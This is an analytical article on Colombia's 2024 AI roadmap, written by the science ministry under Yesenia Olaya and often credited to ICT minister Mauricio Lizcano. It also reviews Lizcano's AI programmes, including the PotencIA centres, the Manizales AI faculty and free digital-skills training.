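# Mauricio Lizcano and Colombia's 2024 AI roadmap

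## Who Lizcano was and who wrote the roadmap

Óscar Mauricio Lizcano Arango (born 1976) is a Colombian lawyer and politician who served as minister of information and communications technologies under President Gustavo Petro from May 2023 to January 2025. In that office he became the government's most visible promoter of artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, then under Yesenia Olaya, wrote Colombia's AI roadmap, or *hoja de ruta*, and launched it on 12 February 2024. People often mistakenly credit the roadmap to Lizcano or his ministry, which was one of several outside bodies that commented on the text.

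### Lizcano's career

Lizcano sat in the House of Representatives from 2006 to 2010 and in the Senate from 2010 to 2018, and presided over the Senate in 2016–2017, according to the speaker biography that MWC Barcelona, a mobile industry trade fair, published while he was minister. He holds an MBA from MIT and a master's in public administration from Harvard. In August 2022 the newly inaugurated President Petro made him director of the Administrative Department of the Presidency (DAPRE), the office that runs the president's administration.

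Lizcano moved to the ICT ministry at the start of May 2023. The same reshuffle brought Olaya to the science ministry, according to the list of appointments in Cesar Noticias, a regional news site. Convergencialatina's *Mauricio Lizcano was sworn in as head of Mintic* (2023) reports that he promised to bring connectivity to the remotest regions and called technology the "cornerstone" of any real economic leap. He did not mention AI in those remarks. By October he was promoting PotencIA, his ministry's AI and digital strategy. He described it in MinTIC's *"El futuro de las entidades está en la tecnología", Ministro TIC* (2023) as a plan to promote, teach and produce AI as a base for economic development.

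Sources differ slightly on when his term ended. On Monday 20 January 2025 El Heraldo (2025) reported that he had resigned in Petro's fourth cabinet reshuffle and would stay until the end of the month. The best official evidence is Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 0268 de 2025* (2025), in which Petro cited a decree of 25 January that made the deputy minister, Belfor García, acting ICT minister. Some accounts date Lizcano's departure to 27 January. Since the 25th was a Saturday, the two dates may well refer to the same handover.

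### Three bodies and one kind of document

The ICT ministry, known as MinTIC, oversees telecommunications, broadcasting, internet access and digital government. *Cumbre Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the proceedings of MinTIC's AI summit, lists two deputy ministers under Lizcano in its opening pages, one for connectivity and one for digital transformation. Most of the ministry's AI work fit naturally with digital transformation.

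The science ministry, MinCiencias, is responsible for research and innovation policy and for training researchers. It was doing its own work on AI before the roadmap came out. On 13 January 2024, it invited applications for a high-level committee of Colombian AI experts to advise the national government on policy (MinCiencias, 2024).

The National Planning Department (DNP) drafts and coordinates policies that cut across ministries. It serves as technical secretariat to the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES), where the president and vice-president sit with the ministers. Colombians also call the council's numbered policy documents CONPES, so a minister who wants "a CONPES on AI" wants a document that the whole cabinet has approved.

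Such a document usually opens with a review of earlier policies and a diagnosis, then sets out objectives and a plan of action that assigns work to particular agencies, and ends with a monitoring scheme, a cost estimate and recommendations to the council. It is mostly useful for administration, because the ministries commit in writing to actions with a final year, and the planning department can then check on them.

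In *La presencia del soft law en el derecho administrativo colombiano*, a master's thesis at the Universidad del Rosario, Medina González (2016) treats CONPES documents as "soft law", meaning instruments that guide conduct without the force of legislation. Congress does not vote on them, so a CONPES on AI cannot create a criminal offence or impose new duties on private companies. Its costs are indicative, so the money still has to come through the budget, and a later government can replace it. The label may not fit everything the council issues, though. Dozens of Colombian municipalities went to court to have two CONPES documents from 2001 annulled as administrative acts, which would make little sense if the documents were only advice.

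The August 2024 draft of the national AI policy, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, has even less weight. On its front page, the planning department (Departamento Nacional de Planeación) warned that nothing in the text was final until the council approved it.

The roadmap also ranks below a CONPES, since it is a strategy document of one ministry. In MinCiencias' launch-day press release, *Colombia ya cuenta con una Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), Olaya announced that her ministry and the ICT ministry would together ask the planning department for technical support with an AI CONPES. She wanted that document to reflect the roadmap's actions and hoped it would be approved in August 2024, which would mark the start of carrying them out. Under her plan, the actions therefore had to wait for a document that her ministry could not issue alone.

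### What Colombia already had

Colombia's first policy to address AI by name dates from 8 November 2019, under President Iván Duque. The planning department, the ICT ministry and the Presidency wrote the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), known as CONPES 3975. Most of it concerned digital technology in general. It aimed to lower the barriers that kept firms and public agencies from adopting the technology, encourage digital innovation, and train people. Its fourth and last objective was to prepare the country for the economic and social changes that AI would bring. The policy was expected to run for five years and cost about 121,619 million pesos.

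Two details of CONPES 3975 bear on the later confusion. First, the science ministry had no part in writing it, and the list of council members at the front includes no science minister. Anyone who had followed Colombian AI policy since 2019 would have associated it with the ICT ministry and the planning department. Second, the policy ended on 31 December 2022, a little over three years after its approval, despite its five-year horizon. So when Lizcano and Olaya took office in May 2023, Colombia had no national AI policy in force, and either of their ministries could reasonably try to fill the gap.

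The Duque government had also published an ethical framework for AI. CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), the national AI policy that the council eventually approved as number 4144, dates the framework to March 2021 and describes it as a set of recommendations for the public sector, with mechanisms that organisations could use to put ethical principles into practice. The policy treats the framework's reach as limited, because it came before the spread of generative AI and the state had no tools to check whether anyone applied it. The framework had international backing, as Colombia had adopted the AI recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in May 2019 and joined UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021.

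The National Digital Strategy 2023–2026 came next. It is the only document from the first phase of the Petro government that both credits Lizcano and has a section on AI. MinTIC, the planning department and the Presidency produced it in 2023, largely by asking every ministry what it was already doing or planning and arranging the answers under eight headings. The fifth covers AI and other emerging technologies. The three bodies proposed research laboratories, a review of existing AI policies, and a "policy roadmap" for the responsible development and adoption of AI. They did not assign the roadmap to any ministry in that passage.

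### Who wrote the roadmap

The roadmap's credits page lists nine people, all from MinCiencias and none from the ICT ministry. Olaya comes first, followed by her two deputy ministers, the director of technological development and innovation, and the head of the legal office. The working team consists of a leader, Emiro Javier Tovar Martínez, and three AI specialists, all from the technological development directorate.

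The ICT ministry appears some pages later, in a list of bodies whose representatives took part. The other outside bodies listed are the Presidency, the foreign ministry, the planning department, the education ministry and two industry associations. The remaining entries are directorates of the science ministry, MinCiencias. MinCiencias thanks them for comments that improved the text, but doesn't specify which comments came from which body. It is therefore unclear how much Lizcano's staff contributed, but their role was to comment on a text whose drafting MinCiencias says it led.

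The document's form also points to the science ministry. The ministry organises part of its work around "missions", large public problems that research is supposed to help solve, and in 2023 it published a guide to designing roadmaps for them. A *hoja de ruta* (roadmap) was therefore already a standard ministry document, and the AI roadmap follows the guide stage by stage.

Other sources also attribute the roadmap to the science ministry. The launch press release does, but the ministry issued that release itself. In the national AI policy of 2025, CONPES also cites the roadmap as the science ministry's work. This is stronger evidence, because the ICT ministry is one of the bodies on that policy's title page and could have claimed a share of the roadmap there, but did not.

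The launch programme, MinCiencias' *Lanzamiento de la Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), is weaker but consistent evidence. Olaya was to help open the morning event at the Universidad Nacional in Bogotá, present the roadmap for half an hour and close the proceedings. The other opening speakers listed were the education minister, Aurora Vergara, and the president's adviser on digital transformation, Saúl Kattan. Viviana Vanegas, the planning department's director of digital development, was to join the first panel. Kattan and Vanegas both appear in the credits of the National Digital Strategy. Of the three bodies behind that strategy, only Lizcano's had no speaker on the programme. The programme shows who was presenting the roadmap as their own work, but Lizcano could still have attended, since ministers sometimes go to events without being listed.

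### Was there another roadmap?

The ICT ministry has no document of the same name that might explain the mistake. The closest candidate is the promise in the National Digital Strategy to design a roadmap. Officials may have seen the science ministry's document as fulfilling that promise. But when the science ministry listed the policies and recommendations that had prompted its roadmap, it named CONPES 3975, the 2021 science policy and the ethical framework, and not the Digital Strategy.

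The summit proceedings are a separate ICT ministry publication on AI from 2024, but they record a conference. Another ICT ministry text called a roadmap could still exist. The word is certainly used loosely. An expert mission on AI that worked in 2021 and 2022 had already subtitled one of its projects "a roadmap for Colombia", and the Digital Strategy called Petro's whole national development plan a roadmap. In May 2025, in slides about data for farming, MinTIC (2025) listed an "AI roadmap policy" among Colombia's AI policies but did not name its author. A reader who found it there, at the ICT ministry's web address, could easily assume that the ministry wrote it.

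The two were probably confused more because of the timing. Lizcano announced the joint work on an AI CONPES in January 2024. A few weeks later, Olaya launched the roadmap and announced the CONPES again in the same speech.

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Announcement of joint work on an AI CONPES | Lizcano, ICT ministry |
| 12 February 2024 | Launch of the roadmap | Olaya, science ministry |
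| 6 August 2024 | Publication of the draft national AI policy | Planning department, with the ICT and science ministries |
| 20–25 January 2025 | Lizcano's resignation and replacement by an acting minister | Lizcano; Petro |
| 14 February 2025 | Approval of the national AI policy, CONPES 4144 | The council |

Lizcano had been out of office for about three weeks when the council approved the policy whose drafting he had announced. CONPES 4144 lists Yeimi Carina Murcia Yela among the council's members as acting ICT minister. She had been one of Lizcano's directors and was presumably standing in for García, who held the acting appointment until Petro named Julián Molina as minister on 6 March. The science ministry also had an acting minister that day, so neither of the two people who had announced the policy a year earlier appears on the list. The government has since changed. In July 2026,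 TeleSemana's *Alexandra Falla Zerrate será la nueva ministra TIC de Colombia* (2026) reported that Falla Zerrate would take over the ICT ministry on 7 August, when Abelardo de la Espriella was due to succeed Petro as president.

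## The science ministry's roadmap of February 2024

The roadmap runs to more than 70 pages, most of which describe AI, its use in business and other bodies' ethical principles for it. The action plan near the end takes up about four pages. The science ministry set no deadline, budget or responsible body for any of the plan's actions, so the text is more useful as a record of what the ministry thought important than as a plan.

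### How the document is built

MinCiencias started from the "challenge" of guaranteeing the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI in Colombia. It turned this into a "mission" for half of the country's organisations to have adopted AI and be using it responsibly by 2033. After a long chapter on where Colombia stood, the ministry divided the work into five areas, each with a problem and an objective. It then listed 130 possible innovations, from chatbots to doctoral scholarships, and drew on them for the action plan. The document ends with a short chapter on monitoring.

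The mission's baseline is questionable. The ministry gave Colombia's "current" adoption rate as 21%, a 2019 figure from IBM's Global AI Adoption Index. It also cited a 2022 survey by DANE, the national statistics office, in which about 9% of more than 8,500 firms used AI. The two surveys probably covered different kinds of firms. Reaching 50% would require a little more than doubling adoption if the starting rate is 21%, but multiplying it by more than five if the rate is 9%.

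The target is also less ambitious than the ministry made it sound. The ministry argued that 50% was in line with the Latin American average of 42% and would make Colombia a regional leader. But earlier in the same chapter, it gave 42% as the global rate in IBM's 2023 survey and 47% as the Latin American rate. On those figures, Colombia's target for 2033 is only three percentage points above the region's 2023 rate.

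Most of the 130 innovations have a technology readiness level (TRL), a score from 1 to 9 on a scale NASA devised for how close a technology is to everyday use. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 3, they have shown by experiment that the idea can work, and at level 4, the technology works in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 7, it has worked in the setting where people will use it. At level 9, the technology has worked in normal operation.

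The ministry printed the scores without defining the scale or explaining how it arrived at them. Some are plausible, such as a 9 for customised chatbots and a 4 for predicting forest fires. But the ministry also gave a 2 to training scholarships and to joint conferences between universities, companies and the state, which aren't technologies and surely existed in Colombia before 2024. The ethics innovations have no scores, perhaps because the ministry recognised that they aren't technologies either.

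| Area | Problem the ministry identified | Innovations | TRL scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | Low public understanding of AI and low trust in it | 25 | None |
| Education, research and innovation | Weak AI skills and little gender diversity | 25 | 2–7 |
| Data and organisations | No ethical or governance frameworks for AI applications | 25 | 6–9 |
| Innovative and emerging industries | Low adoption in companies, industry and government | 25 | 4–9 |
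| Privacy, cybersecurity and defence | Too few AI solutions that improve people's lives | 30 | 3–6 |

In the data area, 14 of the 25 innovations are rated 9, so companies can already buy or build them. The ministry nevertheless classed the area under research and development. If the tools already work, the obstacles are more likely to be cost and lack of experience, the two main barriers in the DANE survey.

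### The five areas and their actions

Experts and members of the public assessed the 130 innovations. The ministry set priorities using these assessments, which it didn't publish. In several areas, the plan's actions have little to do with the problem they are supposed to solve.

**Ethics and governance.** The ministry rated all five themes in this area as high-impact and suggested exploring them. They include transparency for public algorithms, a citizens' advisory council on technology, and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The ministry then repeated 13 recommendations that it had already copied in full from a 2022 report by the OECD and CAF, a Latin American development bank. One is that governments should adopt national AI strategies and roadmaps, although the document is itself a roadmap. The list ends with "automate routine tasks",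 which the ministry does not explain. The diagnosis is also doubtful, since the ministry cites a survey in which 64% of Colombian respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

The roadmap's objective for education, research and innovation is to raise the participation of women and underrepresented groups in AI by 50%. The original 25 innovations include teacher training, AI content for schools and scholarships for doctorates at Colombian universities. After the consultation, the ministry added ten more, including educational chatbots, tutoring systems and automated marking of written work. All ten use AI in teaching, which may be worthwhile but won't by itself bring more women into the field. None of the 35 is specifically for women or an underrepresented group. The ministry also gave no starting figure for Colombia, so nobody could tell whether participation had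 risen by 50%.

The mismatch between the problem and the action plan is worst in the area of data and organisations. The problem is a lack of ethical frameworks, and the 25 innovations include data-ethics policies, audits and privacy by design. In the action plan, however, the ministry listed computer vision, virtual agents, ways to find new customers, risk modelling, custom AI for companies and AI in supply chains, all of which a company could do without any ethical framework.

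**Innovative and emerging industries.** Here the actions do fit the problem. To raise adoption, the ministry proposed automating industrial processes with robots and AI, building "digital twins" (virtual copies of a process or product, used for monitoring and simulation) and using AI to save energy in industry. It left two of its five themes, the internet of things and 3D printing, out of the plan. It also proposed nothing to help small firms pay for these technologies, although it had found that cost was one of the main barriers.

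At the launch, MinCiencias presented the roadmap's privacy, cybersecurity and defence area as a way to make the security forces more effective and protect citizens, with work on the aerospace industry and early detection of threats. Most of the actions are environmental or civil: watching forests and rivers for illegal activity, sorting waste, and giving early warning of floods and landslides. Another is to develop smart cameras and facial recognition to monitor strategic areas. None of the 30 innovations is a privacy measure, and facial recognition would create a new privacy risk. The plan's first two items, cyberattacks and adversarial attacks on AI, are threats rather than actions.

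The only dates are for the policy as a whole, which was to run from 2024 to 2033, with progress reports every six months from June 2024. MinCiencias mapped possible contributors by area but didn't give any of them a task. It placed civil society, in which it included Indigenous authorities, Black community councils and consumer groups, under innovative industries, but it listed human rights organisations under ethics and governance as interested parties.

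The OECD's online entry, *Roadmap for the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (2025), lists estimated spending of €4 million a year. The roadmap doesn't include that figure, and the entry doesn't break it down. The total may cover programmes that the ministry ran alongside the roadmap, such as ColombIA Inteligente, which it announced at the launch. For comparison, CONPES later put the cost of the national AI policy's 106 actions at about 479,273 million pesos up to 2030.

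### Following one action through the plan

The roadmap identified low public trust in AI as a problem and set the objective that 100% of AI applications should protect privacy and be transparent, responsible and fair. MinCiencias proposed that independent bodies should periodically carry out ethical audits of AI systems in sensitive uses. It called for audit standards, trained auditors, a national body or committee to support the work, and a register of audit results, which was one of the roadmap's ethics innovations.

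The action plan covers the register only in its general suggestion to explore all five ethics themes. The ministry didn't choose an auditor, decide which systems to audit first or set a date. In the monitoring chapter, it called for specific indicators for each objective but didn't write them. It proposed regular surveys of public trust, but these would be a poor measure of the audits, because trust could rise without any audits or fall because an audit had exposed a bad system.

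The ministry described a database in which the researchers Juan David Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena had catalogued 113 automated decision systems in Colombia's public sector, with each system's purpose, funding and use of personal data. It could have used this database to set a better indicator, with a first target of auditing a certain number of the systems by a certain year and publishing the results.

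### Whom the ministry consulted

The ministry named 16 experts who had commented on the text: eight from academia, three from the private sector and five from the public sector. None represented civil society. Thirteen covered data and organisations, but only two covered privacy, cybersecurity and defence, both from the public sector. The academics included Gutiérrez and Fabio González, a machine-learning researcher at the Universidad Nacional whom MinCiencias also listed as a panellist at the launch. The 16 were separate from the high-level committee for which MinCiencias had invited applications in January.

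The ministry also held a public consultation, which asked 73 people whether the mission, problems and objectives were relevant, and how likely and how valuable the innovations were. MinCiencias reported the group's make-up in percentages, which are converted below to numbers of people.

| Characteristic | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 57.5% | 42 |
| Private sector and business associations | 24.7% | 18 |
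| Public sector | 11% | 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 4.1% | 3 |
| Citizens, and mixed organisations | 1.4% each | 1 each |
| Men | 74% | 54 |
| Women | 24.7% | 18 |
| Other sex | 1% | 1 |
| Master's degree, doctorate or postdoctorate | 68.5% | 50 |
| Secondary education only | 1.4% | 1 |

The ministry claimed that this group guaranteed broad diversity in gender, education, profession and experience with AI, but men outnumbered women three to one and only one participant had no education beyond secondary school. The ethnicity percentages are consistent with 71 answers, including one from an Indigenous person and five from people who identified as Black, Afro-Colombian, Afro-descendant or Raizal (the Afro-Caribbean people of the San Andrés islands).

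Academics can still give good advice on technical questions, such as whether a flood-warning system is feasible. But the ministry also asked them whether it had found the right problems. One of those was low public trust in AI, which fifty people with advanced degrees are poorly placed to assess. MinCiencias (2024) held regional dialogues on AI from April, after it had launched the roadmap.

### Reactions to the roadmap

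Lawyers reacted mildly. *Towards artificial intelligence*, a client note from the law firm OlarteMoure dated 23 February 2024, summarised the five areas and the plan for an AI CONPES without criticising either. *Roadmap for ethical and sustainable adoption of artificial intelligence*, the sustainability news site illuminem's summary of a piece by the law firm Dentons, was more pointed, noting that the document had "yet to detail specific requirements".

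That remark was about a preliminary version, still open for comments, but it also applies to the final text. One ministry's strategy document couldn't bind companies or other ministries anyway. The science ministry could have set deadlines for its own work, but it didn't.

The ministry didn't publish its eight academic experts' views on the draft. In an infographic about the later national policy, Universidad Externado (2025) credited the roadmap with stressing the need for effective governance structures to ensure the ethical use of AI. The wording is very close to the ministry's launch release, so it is weak evidence of what academics thought. Civil society organisations seem to have held back their public criticism until the draft national policy of August 2024. Gutiérrez was among those who signed a letter about that draft with Fundación Karisma, a digital rights group.

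The ministry's closest thing to an answer is in the roadmap itself, which MinCiencias called a "living document" that it could keep improving, evaluating and adjusting. This makes sense for a list of technologies, which would go out of date within a year or two, but it is a weaker excuse for omitting deadlines and responsible bodies, since the ministry could have revised those later too. According to the OECD entry, last updated in December 2025, nobody had evaluated the roadmap.

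### Which AI risks the ministry covered

The roadmap covers the familiar risks of AI extensively. The ministry warned that systems trained on biased data would repeat the bias, and it summarised the privacy and non-discrimination principles of the 2021 ethical framework at length. On security, it discussed malware, attacks that manipulate AI systems, and autonomous weapons. It also raised the issue of protecting intellectual property from generative AI.

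The roadmap cited a World Economic Forum forecast that 44% of workers' core skills would change within five years, and warned that women, Indigenous people, racial minorities and people on low incomes were the most exposed. It also said the researchers Frey and Osborne had estimated that 47% of jobs worldwide were at risk of automation, but their study was about the United States. The ministry proposed a lot of AI training, but no specific help for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

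The ministry argued that it wasn't viable to deploy AI that used energy inefficiently. But its energy innovations all use AI to save power elsewhere, and none of them would measure or limit AI's own energy use.

The ministry never discussed the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. It came closest in the defence chapter, which mentions that more than 1,300 public figures, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, had called for slower AI development so that its risks could be managed. This presumably refers to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. The ministry didn't mention that question or take a position on slowing down.

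The roadmap addressed human control in a narrower sense. Following the 2021 framework, it called for people to make the decisions at first and later to step in when a system produced unwanted results, with tighter control where the risks were higher. This is a rule for supervising an ordinary decision system, such as one a public agency uses to process applications.

Elsewhere the ministry stated that AI only carries out tasks in response to human requests and has no agency, so responsibility lies with the people who program, train and deploy it. This is a sensible rule about liability because it stops a company from blaming its software, but as a description of AI it takes for granted that people can control it. It also fits badly with the ministry's own discussion of weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves.

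## Lizcano's own AI programme and his case for it

Unlike the science ministry's roadmap, which had no budget, Lizcano's programme at the ICT ministry had money and numerical targets, so it is easier to check. By its own count, the ICT ministry met its main training target. The AI faculty opened but was still small in late 2025, and the two large AI centres got as far as feasibility studies. In its reports on its AI projects, the ministry doesn't say how many of the smaller PotencIA centres opened.

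### His case for AI

Lizcano's argument was mostly economic. In an October 2023 speech to the comptrollers who audit Colombia's regional and local governments, he said that AI should be the base of economic development. MinTIC reported that he also wanted the comptrollers to use AI models in their audits, investigations and handling of complaints. The ministry listed more modest progress alongside the speech: 39 official websites and more than 400 email accounts for public bodies, which are useful but aren't AI.

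In 2024 Lizcano proposed making the state supply the data that an economy built on AI needs. He told a banking conference in Cartagena that he wanted Colombia to become "a data-producing country", according to Colombia One, a news site. He said he would present a bill under which state bodies "will have to produce data" and store it in a form AI could use.

On 8 August 2024, Lizcano extended the argument to the whole region when he opened a ministerial summit on AI in Cartagena, attended by 22 ministers and nine deputy ministers from 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries. According to *Latin America Must Lead in AI Implementation and Development*, the law firm Central Law's repost of a Forbes Centroamérica article, he urged them to start producing technology instead of only consuming it, and to act as a bloc. He argued that the social and technological gaps would widen if they waited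 for developed countries to decide their future. He also asked for ways to finance emerging technologies and for "data sovereignty", which he didn't define.

Lizcano also told the summit that AI could contribute up to 5.4% of the region's GDP, according to Prensa Latina's *Ministerial Summit on Artificial Intelligence in Colombia ends* (2024), which gives neither a source nor a year for the figure. Even if the figure is right, it only weakly supports the case for producing AI, because estimates of this kind usually include the gains from using AI, and a Colombian bank or farm could get many of those from a foreign model.

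Lizcano's staff had a less ambitious idea of what production meant. MinTIC's *Ministerio TIC fomenta uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) reports that the ministry's AI director, Juan Miguel Gallego, presented its strategy to about 300 people from the technology sector. The ministry said that 7.5% of Colombian firms used AI. To raise that share, it proposed education, public policy and wider access to foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build applications), but it didn't propose training a Colombian one.

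The summit ended with the Cartagena Declaration, a joint text on coordinating the region's AI work and widening access to the technology. Prensa Latina had expected all 19 countries to sign it. MinTIC's *Hoy nace en Manizales la primera facultad de inteligencia artificial* (2024) later reported 17 signatures.

Lizcano took his case to Congress on 27 August, when members set up a commission to reconcile nine AI bills. According to MinTIC's *Colombia avanza en la regulación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), he congratulated them on preparing a law founded on innovation that would make Colombia a leader in Latin America. He also mentioned human rights, development and productivity. It's hard to tell from this what he wanted the law to contain, because a law "founded on innovation" could mean subsidies, a regulatory sandbox or few restrictions. The ministry's account doesn't mention any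 use of AI that he wanted to prohibit.

### What he said about risk

Lizcano gave his clearest statement on risk in 2024 at the AI Governance Day of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he named two major risks: that people might end up serving AI when AI should serve them, and that companies and countries might care more about winning the AI race than about safety.

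These worries are larger than most in the science ministry's roadmap. When he worries about the race, he is concerned with the companies and governments that build the most powerful systems, while the roadmap mostly dealt with the organisations that use them.

The measures he offered were educational. He called in general terms for global cooperation, and he wanted AI to be open to everyone because "we need real people to understand what is happening with AI". His examples were the new AI faculty and Colombia's teaching of machine learning and the programming language Python in secondary schools. A better-informed public might eventually press governments to take safety seriously, but that is a very indirect way to slow a race among foreign companies, over which Colombia has little power. Colombia could have backed something more specific, such as international safety tests, but ITU's summary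 of his remarks includes no such proposal.

In Cartagena, Lizcano predicted that it would one day be very hard to tell machines and humans apart. He was explaining that he considered AI the most disruptive technology in history because it can create language, so he may have meant the prediction as a measure of AI's power as much as a warning. The obvious response would be to require chatbots to identify themselves, or to require labels on AI-generated text and video, but the press reports of his speech mention neither. One of the summit's three themes was governance, by which he meant rules for "responsible and ethical" use, but that is too general to address the problem.

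Warning about an AI race is in some tension with urging Latin America to become a leading region in AI, but less than it seems. Colombia was trying to train programmers and get more firms to use AI, which hardly adds to the pressure on the leading AI companies. The tension is greater in Lizcano's speech to Congress, where he put innovation first even when discussing regulation.

### The PotencIA centres

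The number of planned centres kept changing. In April 2024 Lizcano promised "another 100 AI centers in conjunction with the city halls", according to The Bogotá Post's *Colombia's government to contribute 50 billion pesos to new AI center* (2024). The newspaper added that the ministry had recently announced 300 innovation centres focused on AI. Colombia One reported a promise of AI "microcentres" in five municipalities in the department of Bolívar. By 13 August the plan was for 75 PotencIA centres, costing more than 130 billion pesos. Two weeks later the ministry said that these would be in 26 of Colombia's 32 departments, but it didn't explain whether the 75 replaced the earlier 100 or were a first batch.

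The ministry also changed its description of the centres. In its communiqué of 13 August, it said that data scientists and engineers would do advanced research there with industry, and that the general public, especially in neglected areas, would learn to use AI. Two weeks later it described them only as places for teaching AI. The budget works out at about 1,700 million pesos per centre, or roughly US$440,000 at the exchange rate in The Bogotá Post's article. That would pay for a good classroom with computers but would not support a research laboratory for long.

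In July 2026 the ministry published its account of the 2022–2026 term, the *Informe de Gestión* (MinTIC, 2026). One of the ministry's projects, "AI for the Country's Productivity", was meant to work through "virtual" AI centres and microcentres, so at least part of what had been a building programme seems to have moved online. The ministry lists no opened centres among that project's achievements for 2024, 2025 or 2026. It lists first versions of AI tools for public bodies in 2024 and work on 22 AI models in 2025, ten of them national and twelve regional. In 2026 it was preparing, with the Universidad de Cartagena, to spread AI tools to about 200 local public bodies.

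Some centres may have opened anyway, perhaps under the name of a town hall or another agency. But if the ministry had opened dozens, this project would have been the natural place to report it.

The name PotencIA remained in use for a different project, "PotencIA – Gobierno Inteligente" (intelligent government), on which the ministry spent 81,641 million pesos. Its reported results mostly concern open data, information security and digital skills in public bodies. For example, 12,765 people took part in its training in 2025. This is ordinary digital-government work, so the spending on it doesn't show how much went into AI centres.

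The figure for the AI productivity project is also a poor guide. MinTIC gives it as 66,872.8 million pesos, which to the nearest million is the total for the digital-services project just before it in the report. One of the two is probably a copying error.

### Usme and Zipaquirá

The two large centres, in Usme, a district in the south of Bogotá, and Zipaquirá, a town north of the capital, were a separate promise. In April 2024 The Bogotá Post reported that the government would put 50,000 million pesos (about US$12.6 million) into the Usme centre. SENA, the national training service, would run it and teach subjects including cybersecurity, cloud computing and data analysis. The newspaper described Zipaquirá as the first centre of this kind and Usme as the second, as though Zipaquirá were already under way.

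By 13 August the same 50,000 million pesos was to cover both centres, which were now planned as research spaces and "incubators" for new technology. On 27 August the ministry was still contracting their design. According to its 2026 report, the ministry's result for 2024 was two feasibility studies, which it received under a contract with Findeter, a state-owned development bank. It recorded this as 100% of the target and called it a milestone.

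A feasibility study is sensible before spending that much money, but Lizcano had announced the centre in Usme, its cost and its operator months before anyone had established whether it was feasible. The ministry could then meet its target without building anything.

The plan later changed again. Baron (2025) reported in *Caldas Opens Colombia's First AI Faculty With Programs Up to a Doctorate* that by December 2025 MinTIC was talking about AI faculties in Usme and Zipaquirá. In May 2026, two years after the first announcement, the ministry was calling them "new projects" in *Principales resultados y/o iniciativas*, a list of the government's achievements.

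### The AI faculty in Manizales

The faculty belongs to the Universidad de Caldas, a public university in Manizales, the capital of Caldas department. In May 2024 President Petro promised to put the city at the forefront of AI and make it a centre for producing microprocessors. He launched the faculty there on 13 August, calling it "probably a revolution", as quoted in Prensa Latina's *Colombian AI Academy is leading the region*.

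The government set aside 54,137 million pesos for the premises, an existing building of 8,432 square metres. The work, starting in February 2025, was to reinforce and remodel it for 1,228 students. Lizcano said teaching wouldn't wait for the building. He also said that the government was ready to support at least two more AI faculties, and that the Universidad Industrial de Santander had already expressed interest.

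A Colombian university can't offer a degree programme until the education ministry registers it, and the ministry registered the faculty's four-semester technical programme only on 28 February 2025, according to Universidad de Caldas' *Técnico Profesional en Procesamiento y Depuración de Datos para Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). Students learn to clean and prepare data for AI models with tools such as Python and SQL, a database language. This is practical training for a job that AI companies need people to do, and is rather different from the new "brain of the nation" that Petro had in mind.

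By December 2025 the university had created six programmes, from this one up to a doctorate. Three were registered. Of these, two were running and the third was enrolling students for 2026. Baron reports 155 students in the first programme, about 13% of the 1,228 the building was planned for, though the second programme would add some more. The joint investment had passed US$14.2 million, roughly the original budget. The Ministerio de Educación Nacional decided on the university's application for the doctorate only in April 2026, in its *Resolución No. 009073* (2026).

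The ICT ministry also wanted the faculty to train more than 5,000 people in its first two years. This target includes people taking short courses that don't lead to a degree, so the faculty could reach it while producing only a few hundred graduates.

Lizcano claimed at the ITU event, and again before the launch, that the faculty was the first of its kind in Latin America. He accepted that Colombia and other Latin American countries already had AI degree programmes, but said they lacked a university faculty that specialised in AI. The faculty fits this narrow claim only loosely, because its full name is the Faculty of Artificial Intelligence and Engineering. In a statement of September 2024, the governing council of the Universidad de Caldas (2024) celebrated the faculty's creation but also referred to its "new name" and field of study, which suggests that the university renamed and expanded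 an existing faculty.

The claim could still be true if it means that no other Latin American university had put AI in a faculty's name. But the evidence comes from the government, and the press largely repeated the claim. The ministry has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 it described the faculty as the first in Colombia, and in May 2026 it said it was "advancing in the creation" of the first in Latin America, nearly two years after Petro had opened it.

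### Free training

Training has produced more results than any other part of the programme. Lizcano promoted the courses in person. For example, he invited residents of Manizales to enrol when he visited in April 2024, and MinTIC (2024) announced an AI talk at the university for the same afternoon. The government aimed to train a million Colombians in digital skills and "algorithmic logic" to prepare them for AI.

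The table shows the ministry's results for 2024 from MinTIC's *Mentes Conectadas* (2025).

| Programme | What it offers | People certified | Target for 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talento Tech | 159-hour bootcamps in programming, AI, data analysis, blockchain, cloud computing or cybersecurity | 36,943 | 113,070 |
| SENATIC, short courses | Online courses of up to 40 hours | 34,380 | 234,000 |
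| SENATIC, schools | Technical courses in upper secondary education | 33,026 | No separate target |
| AvanzaTEC | Short online courses from companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft | 26,296 | None given |

That makes about 130,000 certificates. AI is only one of the subjects, and the ministry doesn't say how many people chose it. Enrolment was much higher. In AvanzaTEC, 17% of the 154,786 people enrolled earned a certificate, which isn't unusual for free online courses. The bootcamps cost far more. The first phase of Talento Tech cost 52,641 million pesos, or about three million pesos for each person certified. The ministry assigned 298,232 million to the second phase, more than twice the planned cost of all 75 PotencIA centres.

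In May 2026 the ministry announced that it and SENA had trained 1,020,181 people in digital skills, passing the million. It didn't break down the total, so it is impossible to tell how many learned anything about AI.

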